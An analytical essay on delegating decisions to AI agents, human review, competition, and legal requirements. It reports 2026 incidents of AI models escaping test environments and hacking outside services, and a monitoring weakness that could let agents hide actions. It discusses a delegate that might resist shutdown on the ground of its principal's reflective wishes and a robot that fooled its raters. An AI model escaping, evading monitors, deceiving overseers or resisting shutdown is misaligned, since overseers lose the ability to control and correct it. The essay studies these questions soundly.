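The advantage depends on the owner staying out of the decision. If she reviewed the production plan, she would want to cut it from 42 units to 33, which would earn her €1,089 if the rival still sold 24. The rival would expect this and sell more, and both firms would end up back at €900. Here an approval step costs the firm money even though it causes no delay and the manager makes no mistakes. As in the earlier dilemma, both owners hand over the decision, and both earn less than if neither had. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices, owners instead gain from managers who care less about sales, and both firms can charge more.

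All of this requires the rival to know what the manager has been told to pursue and to believe the owner will not step in. This may be hard for a firm to prove when it can change its AI delegate's settings in a minute. Strategic delegation therefore gives a firm a reason to keep human approval in an unhurried negotiation with one supplier, and sometimes a reason to drop it when competing with a rival for a market.

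### What the AI companies did after the incidents of 2026

If losses bring review back, there should have been signs of it at the AI companies in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, while work on customer products continued. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also began to rewrite its main safety document, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own systems had hacked three organisations, and it too paused some training and testing.

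In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

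These decisions partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. People in both companies stopped work they wanted to do and accepted the setback. The September incident also shows that the measures adopted after July had not been enough. Much of the control that OpenAI added was automatic. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes wider monitoring in which one set of programs watches the models and passes suspicious activity to another set for investigation. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

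METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was holding back the general release of new advanced models and delaying the first stage of training for its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he said no incident had caused the delay and called the setbacks to its launches costly. Anthropic will also wait fourteen days before using a newly trained model to help develop later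 ones.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought that caution would pay, but the jump is weak evidence of that. The company had been listed for only eleven days, and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, so a sharp move in either direction was not unusual. Amodei does not seem to trust the market to reward restraint. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he argued that voluntary measures are not enough and that only law can secure wide compliance. He also has a commercial reason to want such a law, since it would hold back rivals who could otherwise use the delay to catch up.

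During the same months, Anthropic was removing approval requests from its products. From 14 August, new sessions of its coding agent Claude Code ran by default, at least on individual and team plans, in a mode where an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. On 22 October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives safety as one reason, because in the company's tests the automated check stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. The software goes back to asking a human after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

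Both developments fit the idea that companies pay for control where they think it prevents losses. Anthropic's managers stepped in on a few very large decisions about their own models and relied on software to check customers' everyday work. Neither development brought back a human who examines each action before it takes effect.

### Losses that fall on other people

The main objection to this view is that a firm counts its own losses and ignores everyone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this objection and list American industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. In each, companies could pass the cost of accidents on to others, and customers and workers could not easily judge the danger. They argue that this competition ended once regulation made companies bear the cost.

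Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a race that has not ended is social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once if it was. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed anyone, so companies have had less reason to make their algorithms safer, and regulators have acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

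A purchasing agent that orders faulty seals is closer to the car, because the order has the firm's name on it. The incidents of 2026 were harder to trace. KTVU notes that Google reported in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Transluce, a research laboratory, examined attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website and found tactics like those of OpenAI's agents, but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points to two more cases that came to light late, one of them a breach of an Australian government health portal, and warns that similar incidents could go unreported. When victims do not know whose agent caused the damage, they cannot sue, and insurers and customers will not hold the damage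 against the firm responsible.

Narayanan and Kapoor would address this through ordinary regulation of each sector, using inspections, liability and labels that tell buyers how safe a product is. Unlike a legal floor, liability makes a firm pay for harm and lets the firm decide how to prevent it, with or without a human reviewer. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a later essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor set out the drawbacks of going much further.

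They also recognise two limits to their argument. It excludes military AI, and they concede that a company could become so large that its mistakes would be catastrophic, in which case its eventually going out of business would be little comfort. They propose to keep any one company from gaining that much power.

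## The view that aligned delegates keep their principals in charge without review

Suppose that the second purchasing firm is right to trust its agent. The agent is intent-aligned, so it tries to do what the firm wants in every order, and the firm's owners are alive, interested and free to give it new instructions. It still acts alone, because the firm would miss the discounted seals if it waited for a human buyer's approval. According to the competitive view, the owners have given up control to gain speed. People who put their hopes in alignment think they have given up very little. The agent is as quick as any rival's, and the owners keep whatever it earns and can take their time deciding what to do with it.

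### Matching a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano set out the main argument for this view in 2019 and called its central premise the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a game theory argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts a player. The second player in such a game cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself, and they can't both win.

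Christiano imagines a world in which people control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI system controls 1%. The typical bad case in his AXRP interview is a system that wants the long-run future to contain paperclips. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the system. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the system does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the system, and people together keep 99% of the future. AI researcher Jessica Taylor had already made this argument. The argument works only if, for any strategy the system could use to shape the future, a similarly sized group of people has an equivalent strategy that wins them a similar amount of what Christiano calls *flexible influence*.

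Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it. The paperclip system has its goal from the start, but people may need a long time to work out what they want. In the meantime, an aligned delegate can gather money, property and knowledge, which are useful for almost any purpose. It can run a business exactly as the paperclip system would, except that the money goes to its principal.

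In Christiano's account, the aligned delegate searches for good plans in the same way as its rival, so it finds them without watching what the rival does. Literal copying would often come too late, as in the duel one of his readers pictured, where a cowboy tries to copy the strategy of shooting first.

A surprise attack is harder to deal with. A small group that can wipe out everyone else doesn't need to outcompete them, and its victims can't use the same plan against an enemy they don't know about. Christiano points out that a large majority can often stop a dangerous minority without copying it, but the majority must first learn of the danger.

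An approval step would weaken the argument by making the delegate slower than the rival it has to match. Christiano has also noted that people who veto every decision they don't understand will permanently rule out many things their AI systems could do for them. He thinks the strategy-stealing assumption is close enough to the truth to serve as a starting point, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The list convinced one reviewer that the assumption is mostly false.

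### The disadvantages of serving a person

Christiano worries most that people may fail to build aligned systems at all. But several other failures on his list remain possible even if every delegate is aligned, because they come from the principal.

People are fragile, so an AI that values only paperclips could threaten to release a plague. A delegate that needs its principal alive to tell it what she wants has more to lose. Christiano notes that machines also depend on infrastructure that an enemy could attack, so either side might have the advantage.

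An enemy could also change the principal's mind without harming her. If a clever salesman persuades the owner of the purchasing firm to buy everything through his platform, her aligned agent will do so. She could protect herself by talking to people only under controlled conditions, but few would accept that. A simple ideology may also persuade more people than a set of subtle values does, in which case those who hold the subtle values can't copy the tactic. Review offers little protection, since an owner persuaded by the salesman would approve the orders too.

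People also care about things other than future influence. Suppose the AI system in Christiano's example spends all of its 1% on gaining influence, while people spend a tenth of their 99% on influence and live on the rest. The system then accounts for about 9% of the spending on influence, so it could end up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano expects this to be a one-time loss, which a majority could partly recover by taxing those who save.

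Preferences about how to gain resources work in the same way. The purchasing firm's owners may not want their agent to lie to suppliers or to ruin the only workshop in a small town. An aligned agent then can't use some strategies that are open to a rival without such scruples. The size of this disadvantage depends on how profitable ruthlessness is. Christiano suspects that most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but says he isn't confident.

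Threats are a harder case. If 1% of agents credibly threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it, the other 99% can't credibly make the same threat, because they care about the world.

### Wei Dai's objection

The strategy-stealing argument assumes that an aligned delegate can plan as well for its principal as an unaligned system plans for itself. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, doubted this of *corrigible* delegates in his comments on Christiano's post. A delegate is corrigible if it lets its principal correct it, overrule it or shut it down. The 2015 paper that introduced the term also required that the delegate not deceive the people responsible for it, that it repair a broken off switch or at least report the fault, and that any systems it builds stay just as easy to correct.

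Dai argued that a delegate that defers to its user must also respect the user's mistakes. The user may not realise that a strategic location, a reputation or a technology with a long lead time will become valuable. If the delegate relies on her for long-term planning, it won't acquire these things, but an unaligned system will. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. Noticing that the program is getting better positions doesn't help him. He can only hand all his moves to a program of his own that plays to win, and then he is no longer choosing them. On this argument, a delegate can't both defer to its principal and keep up with its rivals.

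Christiano replied that he meant something broader by a user's short-term preferences than Dai had assumed. He had in mind an instruction to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than the narrower instruction to start a car company because cars are profitable. The delegate would also follow the user's preferences *on reflection*, roughly what she would want after thinking it through under good conditions. It should buy a strategic location, for example, if she would decide on reflection that the location was worth buying. When it can't tell what she wants, it can get into a good position and ask her later.

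This restores much of the lost competitiveness, but it makes it less clear who is in control. Another commenter pointed out that people who have reflected disagree with their earlier selves about many things, so the actual user may often be unhappy with what her delegate does. Dai noted that if the delegate concludes she would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it may resist when she tries to shut it down. By the 2015 definition, such a delegate is not corrigible.

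Christiano answered that a delegate that understands people well enough to follow this argument should usually be right when it declines to defer. He also accepted that people might want to make delegates corrigible in every case as a safeguard, even where they would not prefer it on reflection. This would bring back some of the disadvantage that Dai described. Dai also noted that a delegate could learn the wrong way to reflect, or start from a wrong model of its user's mind. Christiano agreed that a delegate must be trying to do the right thing, that nobody has clearly defined what that means, and that the plan is most likely to fail here.

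How much a principal loses by keeping the safeguard depends on how often she insists on a mistake. Suppose an owner tells her agent to stop buying from a supplier in Turin, and the agent replies that this will cost her €40,000 a year. If she then changes her mind, as she often will, she has lost almost nothing by having an agent that defers to her. Dai's problem is small if she has given her agent a broad mandate and a handful of firm instructions, but large if she gives it detailed orders about thousands of matters and cannot read most of its warnings.

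### Supervised delegation

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2022) propose *supervised delegation*, in which an AI system makes and carries out decisions on request but has no goals beyond the tasks its principal has given it. It interprets these tasks as a sensible employee would, using the context as well as the literal words. It would not do useful things outside the task or stop its principal from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo regard both limits as advantages because they prevent a gradual slide towards systems that pursue their own goals.

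Tallinn and Ngo's *principle of deference* is that developers should be wary of building AI systems that act even when their principals have explicitly told them not to. The principle applies only to orders not to act, and a delegate may still refuse to do something illegal or unethical. Their reason, which is directly relevant to Christiano's answer to Dai, is that if a system serves someone's ideal preferences, she is no longer the authority on what it should do. It may believe that it understands those preferences better than she does, and so hide information from her or disobey her.

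Supervised delegation relies on users to report when a delegate misunderstood them, acted without instructions or went beyond its task, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. Users can judge these failures more easily than the long-term consequences of a decision. But a system that learns from people's ratings may learn to mislead them. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball. Tallinn and Ngo expect such tricks to become harder to catch as systems improve, and hope that AI systems can help people supervise other AI systems.

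The principle of deference settles who has the last word, but Dai's point about competition still holds. Tallinn and Ngo acknowledge that an AI system that doesn't have to consult people has a speed advantage. They hope that developers will cooperate on alignment, because misaligned systems harm everyone, and might even agree to slow down. They say such an agreement would require a great deal of trust or strong enforcement.

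### When a delegate can safely stop asking

A delegate could also learn when to consult its principal. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study an AI agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can replace an action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent acts without asking, its decision takes effect.

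Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, if acting without asking leaves the agent no worse off than asking would, it leaves the human no worse off either. The first condition is that each side's payoff consists of a shared part and a separate part that its own choices can't affect. The second is that the human's separate part doesn't fall when the agent stops asking.

Suppose that acting without asking raises the agent's payoff by 3. Its choice can't have changed its separate part, so the shared part must have risen by 3. The human therefore gains 3 as well, plus whatever she saves by not having to answer, say 1. Now suppose that she values being consulted, so she loses 5 instead of saving 1 when the agent stops asking. The agent still gains 3, but she is 2 worse off. The second condition rules this out, so the proof applies only to people who want control solely for the sake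 of good results. The dispute about aligned delegates is over whether control matters for any other reason.

The result is weaker if the two sides' interests differ a little. Suppose each side's payoff departs from a common one by at most a cent per decision, and the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and looks about ninety days ahead. If it stops asking in one kind of situation because not asking suits it at least as well, the human loses at most four times one cent times 900,000 decisions, or €36,000. The true loss may be far smaller, but even a tiny difference per decision gives a weak guarantee over very many decisions, which supports Critch's worry about almost perfectly aligned systems.

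Overman and Bayati also tested the game in a small grid world. They added pools of lava after the agent had learned its route, and the human could only substitute a random safe move. The two sides learned to use the approval step at 28% of moves, and the agent stopped entering the lava. This suggests that an overseer who is worse than the agent at the task can still prevent disasters. In a second test, language models played both the agent and the human on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock. This tested whether two programs can learn to coordinate, with no tired or distracted person involved.

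### What being in charge requires

A delegate can serve its principal well without the principal being in charge. For example, the owner of an online bicycle parts shop might have an agent that sets prices, orders stock, answers customers and pays refunds, making about 10,000 decisions a day. Each quarter she tells it to raise profit, keep the stock below €300,000 and never sell below cost, and each month she reads a page of totals. If she read one decision a minute for forty hours a week, she would need more than seven years to finish one quarter's decisions.

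She started the shop to keep old bicycles on the road, but has never written this down because it seemed too obvious. The agent tries throughout to do what she wants. Parts for old bicycles sell slowly, so over one quarter it drops 1,800 of them, each for a sensible reason, and stocks accessories for electric bicycles instead. Profit rises by 8%.

Five conditions might decide whether she is in charge of her shop:

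- The outcomes match her intentions.
- She can revoke the agent's authority.
- She would notice if she had a reason to revoke it.
- If she changed her mind, the outcomes would change.
- She understood the mandate when she gave it.

**Outcomes.** The shop did well on profit that quarter but badly on old bicycles. Even a perfect match between the results and what she wanted would not show that she was in charge. If old parts had been the most profitable line and the agent had kept them only for that reason, she would have had the shop she wanted by luck.

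Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, make a similar point using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A man watching a tennis final goes to make coffee, comes back, and sees Federer win. Rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, but Federer later wins this year's too. The man's belief is true, yet he doesn't know who won, because he would have believed the same if Federer had lost. Being in charge doesn't require outcomes that match one's wishes either, since an owner who makes every decision herself is in charge even if she goes bankrupt.

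The owner can cancel the agent's access today, but how much that power helps her depends partly on whether the shop can run without the agent. If nobody else knows the suppliers or can answer the customers, switching the agent off closes the shop, so she will put up with a lot before doing it. Her power also depends on the agent being corrigible, because an agent that serves the preferences she would have on reflection may decide that she doesn't really want to switch it off.

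The monthly totals show higher profit but don't track old parts. If she reads 300 of the quarter's decisions at random, she has about a 45% chance of seeing any of the 1,800 deletions, and a single deletion will look reasonable. She could notice the pattern by asking which kinds of parts the shop no longer stocked, if she thought to ask.

Christiano gave the best reply in defense of aligned delegates when he told Critch that an aligned agent would tell its principal anything she needed to know. But this agent dropped the parts because it didn't know its principal cared about them, and for the same reason it didn't think the change worth reporting. To discover such a misunderstanding, she needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the agent's understanding of her, such as customer complaints or a friend who still rides a 1985 bicycle.

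Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The first, *tracking*, is that a system would respond if the relevant human's reasons changed, which is also the test Baum and colleagues use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the test to changes in the facts, and want a system to pass it demonstrably in a wide range of circumstances. A program that told wolves from huskies would fail, because it had learned to look for snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

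The owner's agent does quite well by this standard. If she tells it in the fifth week to keep the old parts, it will restock them that day. An agent that accepted changes only in the quarterly mandate would make more than half a million further decisions under instructions she had already abandoned. An agent that followed the preferences she would have on reflection would ignore any change of mind it regarded as an error.

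The tracking condition also allows behaviour the owner would not want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond to the reasons of some relevant human, who may be a designer or a legislator. An agent that steered the owner's orders towards its maker's marketplace could be under meaningful human control by the maker rather than the owner.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish reasons close to an action from reasons further from it, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to each pedestrian and still ignore its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the agent running the shop handled each part sensibly but missed the shop's purpose. A human manager might have learned that purpose in casual conversation, but an AI agent can't be relied on to do so, which is why Baum and colleagues emphasize a written mandate so strongly.

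Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, *tracing*, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who can properly answer for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Likewise, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. If the owner knew what her agent could do and what "raise profit" might lead to, the quarter's results trace back to her. They trace back to her much less clearly if the agent drafted the mandate and she signed it without understanding what it allowed.

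Tracing concerns responsibility, which can outlast control, as it does for the driver. Baum and colleagues argue for an even stricter responsibility. If the agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person, the owner owes the customer an explanation even if her mandate was sound and she inspected the agent's work carefully. She may well deserve no blame. So the law or a customer may rightly hold her to account for a decision she could not change at the time.

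### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to doubt that a delegate's good motives are enough to keep its principal in charge. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. A slave with a kind master may never receive an unwelcome order, but he is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this condition domination and defines freedom as its absence.

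Intent alignment resembles the master's kindness, because both are facts about the motives of the more powerful party. A defender of aligned delegates can reply that even a kind master has a will of his own, while an aligned delegate wants only what its principal wants. If she wants to remain in control, the delegate will want that too and will keep her off switch working. But the switch then works only because the delegate is well disposed, just as a slave whose master has promised to free him on request depends on the master to keep his word. If training had gone slightly wrong, or a later update changed the delegate, the principal would have nothing else to rely on.

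But a powerful delegate is not always a master. In a later book, Pettit imagines someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, to be returned only at a day's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over that evening, he is not dominating the drinker, because the drinker set the terms and can end them. The shop owner might tell her agent to ignore any new instruction until the next morning, to protect herself from her own bad temper. The agent could then disobey her for a night while she stayed in charge. But if it ignored her because it had concluded that a wiser version of her would disagree with the instruction, it would no longer be acting on terms she had set.

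On Pettit's view, then, the owner needs a way to stop the agent regardless of what it wants. The bank could refuse payments after she withdraws her authorisation, and the shop's accounts could be in her name, with a password the agent doesn't have. Neither measure requires her to approve orders. If the company that supplies the agent can change the agent's behaviour overnight without asking her, the company also has the kind of power Pettit describes, even if the agent has no will.

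### The investor and the patient

People already hand over important decisions without reviewing them, and nobody thinks that an investor has lost control of her savings because a fund manager picks the shares. Nor does a patient under anaesthetic approve each cut. The two cases meet different conditions:

| | Shop owner | Investor in a fund | Patient under anaesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes match her intentions | For profit, but not for old parts | Roughly, depending on the market | Usually |
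| She can revoke | Yes, but the shop may have to close for a while | Yes, often within days | Not until she wakes |
| She would notice a reason to | Only if she asks the right question | In part, by comparing the fund with others | No, others watch for her |
| A change of mind changes outcomes | Yes, once she tells the agent | Only if she moves her money | No |
| She understood the mandate | In part | In outline | In outline, if the surgeon explained it well |

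The investor's position is comfortable mainly because she can move her money to another fund and lose little. Her goal is also easy to state and measure. Even so, she isn't good at noticing a bad manager. If a manager falls short of the market by an average of one percentage point a year, and the gap typically varies by five points from year to year, she would need about a hundred years of results to rule out bad luck with the usual statistical confidence. She does better with a fund that follows a published index, because she can check at any time whether it holds the right shares.

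She also controls less than the shop owner hopes to. She decides who manages her money, but has almost no say in what the companies it is invested in do. Someone who owns a business purely for the income might be content with that, but the bicycle shop's owner is not, because she cares what the shop sells.

The patient authorised the surgeon, but she is not in charge during the operation, because she meets none of the conditions that depend on her being awake. The arrangement is acceptable because she agreed to a particular operation that lasts a few hours, other people in the room can object for her, and she will wake up and can then complain, sue or refuse further treatment. An owner who gives her agent a three-month mandate is in a similar position if she can't follow what it does in the meantime. If she reads the results at the end and writes the next mandate herself, she is like a patient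 who wakes between operations and decides whether to have another. If the agent also writes the report and drafts the next mandate, and she signs it because the profit is up, she has lost her chance to refuse.

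## The view that a common legal requirement can protect review

In the earlier example with invented numbers, two competing firms each earned 0.89 per opportunity if both reviewed their delegates' decisions and 0.78 if neither did. Both dropped review anyway, because a firm that was the only one to keep it lost a fifth of its business to its faster rival. If the law made both firms review, neither would lose business to the other by waiting for a person. Supporters of such a requirement think many firms would welcome it, because they want to keep review but would lose business if they did so alone.

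### Hockey helmets

The usual example of this problem comes from ice hockey. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a Newsweek report written after Boston's Teddy Green suffered a severe head injury from a stick. Players went without helmets out of vanity, for fear of ridicule, and because many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that this was foolish but said he went without one "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that he still didn't.

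According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate without helmets when they are free to choose almost always favour a rule requiring helmets when they vote in secret.

Schelling extends the prisoner's dilemma to any number of people. Each person does better by not restraining himself, whatever the others do, but benefits when more of the others restrain themselves. He uses *k* for the smallest number of people who gain by restraining themselves together even if nobody else does. If *k* is everyone, a rule benefits the people it binds only if it covers everyone. If *k* is smaller, a group of at least *k* people can gain by restraining itself, although those who stay out gain more.

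He also distinguishes agreements that hold once people expect them to from those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. The two firms could need either kind, depending on how much business a firm loses by reviewing alone. If it loses between 12.4% and 14.1%, each firm will review as long as it expects its rival to, so a public promise may be enough. If it loses 20%, each firm would break the promise even if it were sure the other would keep it.

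A rule can also change how people see someone who takes a precaution. Schelling notes that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look like a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a purchasing manager who reads every order may look afraid of new technology if she does it by choice, but not if the law requires it.

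### What the rule does to the two firms

Suppose that the law requires review and that a firm which skips it can expect to pay, on average, 0.10 per opportunity in fines. A lone reviewer still loses 20% of its business. A firm's earnings are now:

| | Rival reviews | Rival does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Firm does not review | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Each firm now earns more by reviewing, whatever its rival does. Both review, both earn 0.89, and neither pays a fine.

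A smaller expected fine would also work. Without a fine, a firm gains 0.046 per opportunity by dropping review if its rival reviews, and 0.068 if its rival doesn't. Any expected fine above 0.068 makes review the better choice in both cases, and a fine below 0.046 changes neither firm's decision. Between the two amounts, a firm reviews only if it expects its rival to, so a rumour of widespread cheating could lead firms to stop reviewing despite the law.

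To turn this into money, let 1 stand for €100 and let each firm handle 100,000 opportunities a year. A firm then earns €8.9 million a year when both review. Secretly dropping review brings in another €460,000, or €680,000 if the rival is cheating too. The fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed this gain:

| Chance of being caught in a year | Smallest fine that deters if the rival reviews | If the rival cheats too |
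|---|---|---|
| 50% | €0.92 million | €1.36 million |
| 10% | €4.6 million | €6.8 million |
| 2% | €23 million | €34 million |

If the chance of being caught is 2%, the fine has to exceed two and a half years' earnings to deter a firm. Many firms could not pay that, and courts may hesitate to impose it for skipped paperwork. Better inspection avoids this problem, because raising the chance of being caught fivefold deters as much as raising the fine fivefold.

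### Telling review from a click

Schelling points out that enforcement depends on whether anyone can see what each person does. Everyone in the arena can see whether a player is wearing a helmet, but an inspector can see only that a buyer approved an order, not whether she thought about it. The easiest way to cheat is therefore to keep the buyer and have her approve everything within seconds.

Suppose a firm can comply by having a person click to approve each order without checking it, and that this costs 0.01 per opportunity, catches no mistakes and causes no significant delay. A firm that does this while its rival reviews properly earns 0.92, and the rival earns 0.71. If both do it, they earn 0.77 each, slightly less than they would earn with no law. Customers and courts may also believe that a person checked each order. Such approval is probably the most serious objection to a legal minimum,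 because a law that accepts clicks takes business from honest firms without restoring control.

Inspectors could test buyers instead of counting signatures, for example by slipping 20 bad orders into a buyer's queue without telling her. A buyer who catches 80% of mistakes would refuse about 16 of them, and one who approves every order without checking would refuse none. The test works only if neither the buyer nor the firm's software can recognise the planted orders, and if those orders resemble the delegate's real mistakes.

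### Rivals outside the law

In the market with eleven firms, suppose the law binds ten and the eleventh is abroad. A firm that reviews loses 20% of its business to faster rivals. If the foreign firm can handle unlimited work, it takes that 20% from each of the ten, which then earn 0.71. They would earn 0.78 if nobody reviewed, so they have good reason to campaign for repeal. Here *k* is eleven.

Suppose the foreign firm can at most double its business. It takes a tenth of the business of each of the others, which earn 0.80, and the law is still worth having, though it wouldn't be with two such firms abroad. Speed matters too, because if reviewers lose only 5% of their business, the ten earn about 0.85 even against a foreign rival with unlimited capacity.

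A country can impose human review on some foreign firms by making it a condition of doing business there. This works on a bank that wants the country's customers, but it has little effect on a manufacturer that competes for seals on the world market and sells nothing in that country.

Governments have another reason to fear acting alone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states put their own strength first because no authority above them guarantees their safety, and that voluntary pauses by industry "cannot change this reality". On this view, a country that slows its own firms gives countries that don't an advantage in military power as well as in trade. Only an agreement between governments, with some way to check compliance, would remove that advantage.

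### Reviewers who make decisions worse

A floor also binds firms whose reviewers do more harm than good. Some buyers catch too few bad orders to repay their cost, and others also refuse good ones. Over 100 opportunities, a buyer who catches 80% of the bad orders prevents losses of 16 and costs 5, for a gain of 11. Each good order she refuses loses 1, so the firm would do better without her if she refuses more than 11 of the 98 good ones. She may well be that cautious if her boss blames her for bad orders but never hears about the good ones she turned away.

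If the law doesn't require review, a firm can discover that its reviewers are doing harm by watching a rival that has no reviewers. A law that requires every firm to use review removes that comparison. It may also stay in force after it stops being useful, because review costs more than it saves once delegates rarely make mistakes. Lawmakers could set an expiry date, so that they have to look at the evidence again, or require firms to show that their checks, whether done by people or programs, catch a given share of planted mistakes.

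### Slowing or limiting the delegates instead

The law could also require every order to wait an hour before it takes effect, whether a person or an AI placed it. The autonomous firm's agent could no longer win the discounted seals by accepting within seconds, and the reviewing firm would lose no business by having its buyer look at the order. Both firms would review because 0.89 is more than 0.78. To enforce the rule, an inspector would only need to check the times on the orders. Securities markets already use similar rules, such as trading pauses.

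If competition on speed is the only reason firms drop review, a compulsory delay is better than compulsory review. A delay does too little when a firm's mistakes mostly hurt others, because the firm has little reason to review however much time it has. It also does harm when everyone benefits from a fast response, such as a bank's software blocking a fraudulent payment.

A cap limits what a delegate may do. The law might forbid delegates to sign contracts above a certain value, or ones that the firm can't cancel within a week. If this cut the loss from a bad decision from 10 to 2, firms would earn 0.94 without review, more than the 0.89 they earn with review and no cap. The cap is better if it blocks fewer than about 5% of good decisions. It suits cases where the worst losses come from a few recognisable kinds of action that reviewers often miss. It would not have helped the head of the research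 group whose AI secretary turned away her students, because each refusal was small and harmless by itself.

Compulsory review is better when a person can recognise a bad decision that no general rule describes and other people would bear the loss. It is also the only one of the three that requires a human to judge individual decisions, which matters to people who value control for more than its results.

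### The AI companies ask for a common pace

In 2026, companies competing to build the most capable AI systems began asking for a rule that would apply to all of them. They were mostly concerned with the pace of development rather than human approval of each decision a delegate makes, but their reason was the same as that of hockey players who favor a helmet requirement. They would accept a limit if their competitors had to accept it too.

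Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that if one company paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

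Anthropic retained some promises that depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. The second promise is like a hockey player's offer to wear a helmet once all the other players do. Unlike the player, though, Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information about what its rivals are doing.

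In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for this with White House officials.

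Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors sit inside some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. The evaluators are the most useful part of the plan for a common legal requirement, because someone working inside a company has a much better chance of telling whether it is complying or only producing paperwork.

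Amodei thinks that some agreements between companies need government support for legal reasons. A coordinated pause, like a cartel, is an agreement between competitors to hold back. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that such a pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

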